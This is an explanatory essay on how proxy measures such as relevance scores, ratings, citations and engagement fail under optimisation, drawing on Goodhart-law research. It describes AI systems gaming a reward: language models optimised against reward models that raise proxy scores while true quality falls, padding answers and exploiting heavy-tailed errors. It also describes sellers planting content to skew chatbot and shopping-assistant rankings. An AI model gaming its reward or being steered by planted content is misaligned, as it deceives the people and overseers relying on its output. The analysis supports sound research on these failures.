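# How proxy measures of relevance, trust and quality fail when AI agents optimise for them in attention markets

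## What the proxies measure and what an attention market is

Search engines, recommender systems and AI agents choose what to show people, but they cannot observe what a person wants, such as a useful answer or an honest seller. Instead, they rank by things a computer can count, such as matching words, star ratings, citations and clicks. What the person wants is the *goal*, and the measurable quantity used in its place is the *proxy*. A proxy can follow its goal closely for years and then stop doing so once people or automated systems try to increase the proxy. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. It matters more now because AI systems can write the pages, rank them and choose among them.

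In 2024, Reece Rogers, a writer for the magazine WIRED, found that Google's ranker, the system that scores and orders search results, had put a copy of one of his articles above the original. According to Inquirer's *AI-generated spam ranks higher on search engines than originals*, the copy was on a site full of AI-generated text and had only a few changes, with a hyperlink to the original at the bottom. Rogers then found plagiarised work on the site in ten other languages, and articles taken from TechCrunch and Reuters. The copy of his article gave readers nothing that the original lacked, yet it ranked higher, even though Google had announced that April that changes to its search had cut low-quality, unoriginal content by 45 percent.

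Google News had a similar problem. In 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, Google said it tries to deal with spam but does not focus on whether a human or an AI wrote an article. This policy is defensible because a machine-written article can be useful. But the ranker then has to use other signals to distinguish useful articles from reworded copies, and whoever makes the copies can optimise for those signals too.

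### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries adopted targets for quantities that had moved steadily with inflation. According to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), the relationship broke down in most cases once the bank targeted the quantity. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, stated that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His claim is about correlations and does not require anyone to cheat. That two things have moved together in the past is weak evidence that they will still do so when somebody changes one to steer the other.

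Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim at around the same time, and versions of it go back to 1969. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, school achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know while teachers are aiming at general competence. When the scores become the purpose of the teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse as well.

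The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her 1997 article, *‘Improving ratings’*, was about audit in British universities, and in it she credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had put it in similar words the year before. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, places the sentence in her discussion of examination performance. She argued there that an upper second becomes a poorer measure of a student's performance as everyone comes to expect one. Goodhart cited her wording in a 2015 encyclopaedia entry.

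Strathern's version is the most memorable of the three and the bluntest. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, whereas Strathern said that the measure stops being good. The weaker versions are probably safer for studying rankings, because they leave open how far a given proxy fails and how hard someone has to optimise for it before it does.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that Goodhart's law applies especially strongly to AI. Training a deep-learning model means adjusting its parameters to minimise a numerical loss computed over the training data, so a measure is the target from the start. Later writers have sorted the ways in which proxy and goal diverge into four mechanisms, only one of which involves an opponent trying to exploit the measure.

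### Four proxies

Four proxies do much of the work in ranking pages, sellers, papers and posts.

| Proxy | What the system records | Goal it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | The ranker's estimate of how well an item meets the need behind a query | Usefulness to the person searching |
| Trust rating | Feedback from past dealings | Honest and competent conduct |
| Citation count | The number of later works that cite a paper | Quality of the paper |
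| Engagement | Clicks, watch time, likes, replies, shares | Value to the user |

Each proxy was informative at first, mostly because people produced it as a by-product of doing something else. For relevance, the proxy was how often a page used the words in a query. Someone explaining how to prune roses has to use the words "prune" and "roses" often, so counting them gave a search engine some evidence of what the page covered. Search researchers even treated it as a basic axiom that more occurrences of the query's words should raise a document's score. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, point out that the axiom depends on why the words are there. Once the author writes in order to rank, the count reflects the wish to rank as well as the subject of the page.

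Ratings worked similarly. The buyer who left one had received the goods and usually had little to gain by lying, and a seller who cheated people could expect some of them to complain. Researchers cited work they had built on or argued with, so a high citation count reflected the judgement of many informed readers, most of whom had no stake in the paper's success. Hyperlinks provide the same sort of information about web pages. Engagement is informative because people tend to click on things that interest them and stay with things they enjoy. Google reasoned this way in a 2012 blog post, quoted by Thomas and Uminsky, which said that if viewers watch more YouTube, it signals that they are happier with what they have found.

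Each of these proxies differs from its goal even when nobody is trying to game it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though they make no sense as causes of stroke. The records could only show who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

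A gap of this kind is often tolerable. If ratings are too high for some honest sellers and too low for others, more or less at random, a buyer who follows the ratings still does better than one who guesses. The gap becomes a problem when the errors stop being random because someone has learned in which direction the ratings err and has a reason to create more errors.

### Attention markets

That reason comes from the scarcity of attention. Herbert Simon explained this in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, so the neighbourhood soon had many rabbits, and a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a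 wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to allocate the available attention among too many sources.

Simon thought that the receiver bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them. He also proposed a test for any information system, which is that it reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A ranker does well on this test because it can go through millions of pages and return ten.

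An *attention market* is a setting in which many parties compete to be seen, cited or chosen, and a ranking allocates the scarce attention of people or AI agents among them. The word "market" is a little loose, since places in the ranking are often not sold, but they are still worth money. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025), a study of how sellers can rise in the product rankings of AI shopping assistants, cites earlier research which found that people examine and click the top results far more than the rest, and that a firm gets fewer clicks for every competitor listed above it. A small change in a product's score can therefore shift a lot of trade, even when the product itself has not changed.

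*Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides the history of the web into three eras, and what competitors are after has changed over time. On the early web, firms competed for the clicks of people who were searching, and Google auctioned advertising places beside the results. Google weighed each bid alongside a "Quality Score" for the advertisement's relevance, so a proxy helped decide who won even where attention had a price. On the mobile web, the feed replaced the search box, and platforms measured how long people stayed.

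In the third era, which Yang and colleagues see beginning now, the attention that counts is that of an AI agent carrying out a task for someone. Shared protocols let agents call on outside tools and services through a common interface, and the directories of these services resemble the old yellow pages. As the directories fill up, agents have to choose among services, which compete to be "selected and invoked by autonomous agents". Yang and colleagues call this the *Agent Attention Economy*. In it, how often agents call a service replaces click-through rates as the measure of success. They expect advertising, recommendation engines and perhaps auctions aimed at agents to follow.

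Much of this was a forecast when they wrote it. Part of it has since happened, in that a chatbot now does the reading, though a person still does the buying. Semafor's *AI is the latest gatekeeper between brands and buyers* (2026) reports that companies now write advertising copy for bots, and that some produce large amounts of positive content about themselves, hoping to rank better in AI results.

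An AI agent's attention is scarce, even though it reads fast, because it needs only a few of the options it reads. An agent that has to book a flight to New York books one flight and rejects the other listings, however many it reads.

### Who is doing the optimising

In an attention market, the optimiser can be the platform that ranks, a party that it ranks, or an agent that selects on someone's behalf. Nachimovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction in search between ranker agents, document agents that write or edit pages, and query agents that turn a user's need into a search.

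The platform chooses the proxy and tunes its ranker to increase it. For example, a video site can train its recommender to maximise hours watched, even if no video maker knows about the measure. The platform's *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard it searches for or trains towards high values of the proxy, can be very high because every viewer's behaviour provides training data.

The ranked party can't control the proxy, so it works on its own content, and AI has made that much easier. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, built document agents from little more than a prompt that tells a language model to edit a page for a given query, "aiming for the highest rank", and supplies past rankings as hints about how the undisclosed ranker works. Bagga and colleagues tested an even simpler approach, in which a seller asks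 a chatbot in one sentence to rewrite a listing so that a language model will tend to rank it above its competitors. The first team required the edited page to stay very similar to the original, and the second required the listing to stay factual. Neither request mentions any benefit to the reader or shopper. They may still benefit, since a clearer description can both rank higher and be more helpful, but that would be a side effect of the instructions.

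A *selecting agent* chooses sources, products, tools or other agents for its user. In some ways it defends the user against the other two. Nachimovsky and colleagues note that an agent can send many versions of a query to several rankers and merge the lists, so that no single platform determines the result. But the selecting agent also needs proxies. In the data of Bagga and colleagues, one shopper asks for a solid toaster that won't ruin the toast or throw it onto the floor. The agent can't try the toasters, but it can read listings and ratings, most of which sellers and earlier buyers wrote. Experiments are needed to show how well agents choose on that basis.

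These positions can all be filled at once. A platform may train its ranker on clicks while a seller's AI rewrites a toaster's listing and a buyer's AI reads it. In that case, nobody examines the toaster itself until it is delivered.

### Gaming and drift

*Gaming* means deliberately raising one's own proxy value without a matching gain in the goal. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how self-serving blog posts skew chatbots' answers. It recounts a harmless demonstration by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, who used the technique to cast himself as the journalism industry's champion hot-dog eater without getting any better at eating hot dogs. Gaming also takes commercial forms. Thomas and Uminsky list fake clicks, reviews and followers, and note that whole marketplaces sell them.

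Under this definition, an edit is gaming only if it is meant to raise the page's score and doesn't improve the page by as much. Google's search policies define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, and the policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI-written responses. That rule concerns the publisher's purpose, but many people who edit a page to rank higher also improve it. Bardas and colleagues use the industry term "white hat" for edits that harm neither the document's quality nor the wider search ecosystem.

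*Drift* is the unintended loss of a proxy's link to its goal when optimisation changes what people produce, choose or measure. YouTube's use of watch time is a likely example. Google wanted satisfied viewers but measured hours watched. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on AI at the company, later said that this favoured conspiracy theories as a side effect, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying will watch more YouTube. This is one former insider's account rather than a measurement, but the mechanism he describes could operate even if Google didn't want such videos and their makers believed what they said and never looked at watch-time figures.

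It can be hard to tell gaming from drift by looking at a page. Nachimovsky and colleagues observe that keyword stuffing used to take extra work after the writing was finished, which made it a fairly clear sign of intent. Publishers now use language models to do the writing itself, for many different reasons. If a shop owner asks a chatbot to tidy up her grammar, and the ranker happens to score machine-written prose higher, her page rises even though she wasn't trying to game the ranking. Nachimovsky and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers go beyond sorting edits by motive and look for ranking mechanisms that remove the reward for strategic edits without penalising people who were only updating their pages.

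## How optimising a proxy separates it from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's basic set-up, someone cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, and keeps every item whose proxy score is above a cut-off. A search engine does roughly this when it shows the ten highest-scoring pages out of a million. Raising the cut-off is one way to optimise harder for the proxy.

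### The four mechanisms

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from error in the proxy. Items that score high on the proxy tend to score high on the goal, but they also tend to have errors in their favour, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for error. Suppose a site ranks two hundred plumbers by star rating. The plumber at the top is probably good at the job, but has probably also been lucky with his customers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone.

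*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selecting for a proxy leads to values so extreme that the proxy's usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification that was accurate enough only in ordinary cases, or the world may work differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. In search, counting the word "prune" usually helps to find pages about pruning, but a page that uses it four hundred times is probably a list of keywords. A ranker that learned from ordinary pages to favour higher counts will put that page at the top.

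In *causal Goodhart*, acting on a correlation changes it. Suppose careful publishers check their facts and also print a biography of each author. Biographies will then predict accuracy, because carefulness causes both. If a platform asks all publishers for biographies, it will get more biographies and the same number of errors. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the original relationship perfectly. Their example is a planner who uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many that the windmills change the wind.

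*Adversarial Goodhart* requires other people with goals of their own. A seller who knows which proxy the ranker uses, for example, may have a chatbot rewrite her listing to score better on it. The people in charge may also create the problem themselves by paying for the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. A video platform that pays by the view takes the same risk.

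Of these, only adversarial Goodhart is gaming, and the others are forms of drift. In practice the two overlap, because an adversary usually exploits one of the other mechanisms. For example, someone who deliberately writes the page with four hundred uses of "prune" is exploiting an extremal failure that was already in the ranker.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as

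M = G + noise

and it is simple enough to work through with numbers. Let G follow a standard normal distribution across items, so that the average item has a G of 0 and an item with a G of 2 is better than about 98 percent of the others. Let the noise follow the same distribution, independently of G. Half of the variance in M then comes from the goal, and the correlation between M and G is 0.71.

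The best estimate of the goal G for an item with score M is M/2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule, which multiplies the score's distance from the average by the variance of the goal divided by the sum of the variances of the goal and the error. Here that fraction is one half.

Suppose a ranker picks the item with the highest M out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. M has a standard deviation of 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the winner's M averages 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58. The winner's expected G is half of that, 2.29. If the ranker ranked by G instead, the winner's G would be 3.24 on average.

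| Number of items | Winner's M | Winner's expected G | G of the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner's score overstates its quality by 1.09 with ten items, 2.29 with a thousand and 3.44 with a million. But the winner also keeps getting better, and its expected G is always 71 percent of the best available. In this model, searching more items never lowers the winner's expected quality, but it raises quality by less than it raises the score.

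The correlation between M and G does weaken among the items with the highest M. Within the top 1 percent, it is only about 0.30, because these items have similar scores and much of the remaining difference between them is noise. Someone who audits a ranker by looking only at its top results could easily conclude that the score is nearly worthless, even though selecting by score is why those results are so far above average.

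Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat. Its solution is to "just use Bayes", which means replacing each score with the best estimate of the goal G given that score. I think the two claims are compatible.

Halving every score corrects the forecast for each item but keeps the items in the same order, so the ranker still picks the same item and falls short of 3.24.

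The correction can change the order when some scores are noisier than others. For example, one seller might have a score of 3 from a handful of ratings, with a noise variance of 4, and another a score of 2 from hundreds of ratings, with a noise variance of 0.25. The estimates of G are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the seller with the lower score is the better choice.

### When the errors have heavy tails

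These results depend on the noise being normally distributed. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations in an item's favour occurs about once in a billion draws. Very large errors are more common in some real systems. For example, a bug that counts every review a thousand times gives a product a score that no amount of quality could produce. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises.

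Suppose an item has an M of 20. If the noise is normal, G and the noise are most likely both about 10, because two deviations of 10 are far more likely than one of 20. Suppose instead that the density of the noise falls with roughly the fourth power of its size. An item with a G of 4 needs noise of 16 to reach 20, and an item with a G of 0 needs noise of 20. Noise of 16 is only about 2.4 times as likely as noise of 20, but a G of 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than a G of 0. So nearly all items with an M of 20 have an ordinary G and very large noise.

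The next table compares the normal noise with heavy-tailed noise that has the same average and variance (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). The correlation between M and G across all items is still 0.71.

| Item's M | Expected G, normal noise | Expected G, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
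| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is at least as good as the normal one. Above that, expected G falls as the score rises. The highest-scoring of ten items has an expected G of about 1.1, almost the same as with normal noise. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 it is about 0.7, and for the highest-scoring of a million about 0.06, which is hardly better than picking an item at random.

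*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal value of the selected items approaches the average for all items if the error is independent of the goal and slightly more than heavy-tailed in the sense above, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value instead grows without limit.

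The condition on the goal's tail matters in attention markets because a few pages or products may be far better than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when goal and noise both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, M becomes an excellent measure at the top, so an extreme score usually belongs to an extremely good item. When the noise has the heavier tail, the correlation between M and the goal turns negative among the top items.

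When a goal has an upper bound and the noise in its proxy follows a power law, there is a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A ranker that returns ten pages out of a million is a thousand times more selective than one that returns the top 1 percent. The limit is a worst case in some respects, since problems begin only at much stricter selection when the goal also follows a power law. Still, it suggests that a high correlation measured on ordinary items is poor evidence about the top ten.

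El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a toy recommender. Each piece of content is represented by a number, and a user is most satisfied by content close to her fixed preference, but her stated wishes drift towards what she has already consumed. For 100 rounds, the recommender adjusts its next suggestion according to her answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang sampled 100,000 versions of this recommender and scored each with a proxy whose only error was underestimating how strongly past content shifts the user's stated wishes.

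The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. The version with the highest proxy value scored 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the goal, whereas the best version scored 56,539 on the goal. Choosing by the proxy therefore lost about 98 percent of the achievable satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this result as compelling evidence about real systems, and a simulation with one number per item can't provide such evidence. But it shows how a single wrong parameter in a feedback loop can produce the kind of large, rare error described by the theory.

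Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models have heavy-tailed errors. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers, as a proxy for what people would prefer. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written sequences and also ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous, and the search found no scores high enough to cause the catastrophic case. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues add that real errors are probably not independent of the goal, and that heavy-tailed distributions are common enough elsewhere that future reward models may have them.

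### Absent, benign, weak and strong forms

A proxy that fails may stop being informative, stop helping, or do damage. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) separate these outcomes by examining what happens to the items above a cut-off as the cut-off rises. They introduce their model of the goal G and the proxy M as G = M + noise but prove their results for M = G + noise, the form used throughout here.

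| Form | Correlation of M and G above the cut-off | Expected G above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The example with normal noise is benign because the winners keep improving, even as M becomes less and less useful for distinguishing among the top items. The heavy-tailed example is weak because the expected value of the goal ends up at the average, which is well above the minimum.

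El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier version defines the labels slightly differently. It calls the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, as shown by a negative correlation between M and G among the top items. By that standard the heavy-tailed example is strong, since above a score of about 3 a higher M means a lower expected G. The earlier definition is probably more useful for deciding whether to keep optimising, while the later one describes where the process ends.

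Majka and El-Mhamdi's main contribution is to drop the assumption that noise is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the noise, the effect remains benign even if they are dependent. In their other case, the noise is heavy-tailed and the worst items tend to have the largest errors, so the expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because very large errors are then even more strongly associated with very bad items.

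An attention market may be closer to that case than to the independent one. A publisher with nothing to offer can rank only through errors in the proxy, so it has more reason to look for them than a publisher that can rely partly on a good page.

### Overoptimised reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the divergence directly in 2022. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are dated, but the design is still instructive. The difficulty in any such experiment is knowing the true goal. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its score as the goal. They had this "gold" model compare pairs of answers, which produced 100,000 verdicts. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these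 verdicts, keeping back a tenth for testing.

They then optimised a language model against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, as in the worked example above. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the model itself so that it produces answers with higher proxy scores.

Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system and the original model, to measure how far optimisation had gone. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two assign to the optimised system's outputs. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10, 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000.

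In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The curves that fitted the gold score were:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first and β sets how quickly the benefit erodes. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve bends more slowly and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. Its predictions held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

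Regressional error alone can't explain these curves. With normal noise, the expected goal rises whenever the proxy does, as it did in the worked example. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret α as reflecting regressional error and attribute β mostly to extremal failure. They suggest that extremal failure might occur if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, because the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

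Better proxies delayed the decline. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and more training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model, on the other hand, neither overoptimised more nor reached its peak sooner. (They compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.)

A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by occasionally producing an answer that the proxy vastly overrates, while being no more useful than before.

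An important limitation of the experiment is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues measured how far the small models drifted from the large gold model, so their figures leave out any further gap between the gold model and people. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

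### Why the true reward can fall after rising

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to data rather than deriving them from theory. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for a simpler setting, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward at each step. Each way of behaving can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. These points fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Maximising the reward means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid.

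The true reward and the proxy point in different directions. As long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to follow it in whichever direction still increases the proxy. If that direction points away from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. Each further face turns the path again and can have the same effect. A fall is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is wider.

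A feed with ten slots is a rough analogy. At first, a recommender can replace dull posts with ones that are both more engaging and more valuable to the reader. Once it has made all those swaps, it may only be able to increase engagement by replacing a valuable post with a slightly more clickable one.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in randomly generated environments, including small grids, trees and networks of up to 512 states, with pairs of true and proxy rewards at various angles. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so their description of the effect as common but not universal seems right. The percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards and can't be applied to search engines or feeds.

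The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Someone who knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below its maximum possible value times the sine of that limit. For a limit of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. In the experiments, this rule always prevented the fall in true reward, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it protects against every true reward within the angle, including those for which further optimisation would have been good. If the assumed limit is too small, the rule no longer gives this protection.

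### When some people are better at gaming

The people being ranked can also introduce error into M, and the size of that error depends on how much they care about their ranking. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) build an economic model of this in which people differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can raise the action above its natural level. An observer sees only the resulting action, which mixes the two. Frankel and Kartik apply the model to credit scoring, school testing and web search. A related paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, spells out the search version.

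In this 2019 paper, a website's natural action is its real relevance to a query, and its gaming ability is how cheaply or willingly its owners do search engine optimisation. The amount of manipulation is proportional to gaming ability multiplied by the weight the search engine puts on the signal.

A simplified version fits the notation used above:

M = G + stakes × gaming skill

Let G and gaming skill be independent, each with a variance of 1. The share of M's variance that comes from quality is then 1/(1 + stakes²). The table also shows the expected traits of the item with the highest M among 1,000 items.

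| Stakes | Share of variance due to quality | Winner's expected G | Winner's expected gaming skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 3.08 |

At stakes of 0, M measures quality perfectly. At stakes of 1, gaming does exactly as much damage as the random noise did in the first example. At stakes of 3, the winner is only about one standard deviation above average in quality but about three above average in gaming skill. The ranking is still informative, but mostly about gaming skill. This illustrates Frankel and Kartik's central result that as the incentive to take higher actions grows, the actions become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural behaviour.

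The incentive to manipulate a measure can grow because a high rank becomes more valuable, because manipulation gets easier, or because more people start using the measure. Frankel and Kartik show that letting more observers see people's actions can make the information worse for those already using it. Suppose a marketplace's star ratings work reasonably well, and then AI shopping assistants begin to read them too. A fifth star is now worth more to every seller, so sellers put more effort into getting it, and the ratings become less reliable for the marketplace's own customers.

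The damage in this model comes entirely from differences in gaming skill. If every seller has a skill of 1, then M = G + stakes. Every score rises by the same amount, so the resources sellers put into gaming don't change their order.

However, a seller who stops gaming while the others continue falls in the ranking. At stakes of 3, a seller with a G of 2 belongs in the top 2 or 3 percent. If she alone stops, she ranks where a seller with a G of −1 normally would, below about 84 percent of sellers.

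This is why cheap AI writing tools could make rankings either more or less accurate. They make manipulation easier, which raises the stakes term, but if they bring everyone to a similar level of skill, they also shrink the differences that put documents in the wrong order. Competitions among document agents can help measure which effect is larger.

Gaming causes trouble even when all sellers game equally, if a site uses a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. Suppose a marketplace gives a badge to every seller with an M above 2. About 2 percent of sellers earn it when nobody games, but about 84 percent earn it when the stakes are 3 and all sellers are equally skilled at gaming.

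## Relevance scores in search

People use "relevance" to mean three things. Suppose someone has spilled red wine on a wool carpet and searches for "red wine wool carpet". A page is *topically relevant* if it is about wine stains on wool carpets. It is *useful* if it helps this person get the stain out without ruining the carpet. Its *relevance score* is the number a ranker computes for it. A page that recommends bleach is topically relevant and may score well, but it isn't useful because bleach destroys wool.

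A relevance score is a proxy for usefulness, which is the goal. Topical relevance matters mostly because researchers can measure it. They show people a query and a document, ask whether the document is relevant, and use the answers to evaluate rankers. But someone judging a page about carpet stains, for example, has no stained carpet to test it on, so they can't tell whether the advice works.

### How rankers estimate relevance

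Most search methods follow the *probability ranking principle*, which means they list documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. Nachimovsky and colleagues give the conditions that Stephen Robertson set out in 1977 for this order to be optimal. The relevance of one document must not depend on the others, and all users must have the same utility function. The independence condition often fails, since a second page with the same advice is of little use to someone who has just read the first.

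The principle also takes the documents as given. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that the principle can be suboptimal when publishers change their documents in response to rankings, and that a ranker with some randomness sometimes serves users better. Suppose 60 percent of people who search for "jaguar" want the animal and 40 percent want the car. A ranker that follows the principle puts an animal page first. If all publishers want first place, they will all end up writing about the animal, and people who want the car will find nothing. If the ranker sometimes put a car page first, some publishers would keep writing about cars. However, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2019) proves that when publishers keep making changes that improve their own position, they eventually reach a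 stable state under the principle, which may not happen under other ranking methods.

Rankers estimate relevance in several ways. The classic word-overlap score, BM25, gives a page points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. Repetition helps less and less. With common settings, a word that occurs f times on a page of average length contributes its rarity multiplied by

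2.2f / (f + 1.2)

BM25's factor for how often a word appears is 1 for one use, 1.96 for ten uses and 2.19 for 400. A page gains little by using "wool" 400 times, but a lot by using every query word at least a few times. BM25 therefore rewards pages that contain the right words but no answer, such as a shop's list of wool carpets in "wine red". It scores good advice about getting merlot out of a rug at zero, because the advice uses different words from the query.

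*Embedding* rankers avoid the vocabulary problem. A neural network turns the query and the page into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the two texts are similar in meaning. Because the score rewards similarity, a page that restates the question at length, or gives bad advice in the right terms, may score as high as a page with good advice. Two such rankers, E5 and Contriever, appear in many of the experiments below.

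The newest method uses a language model to judge whether a page is relevant to a query. In principle, the model can detect that a page never answers the question. But the style of the writing may also affect its judgment, especially when that style resembles the model's own.

### The Bing bug

None of these scores shows whether people found what they needed, so search companies also measure what their users do. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Two of Microsoft's top long-term goals for Bing were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great improvement.

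Kohavi and colleagues explain that people with bad results had to search again, and that the advertisements had become more relevant compared with the results around them. They break the number of queries down as follows:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, researchers decide how many users see each version, so only sessions per user and queries per session can show an effect. More sessions per user is a good sign because satisfied users come back, but more queries per session often means that people are struggling to find something.

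Suppose people have ten search sessions a month and make two queries in each, for a total of 20. If worse results push them to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises 10 percent to 22. If they later become annoyed and cut back to eight sessions, it falls to 17.6. A short experiment would record only the rise. Kohavi and colleagues don't report sessions per user for the bug, so their claim that users would eventually have left is an inference.

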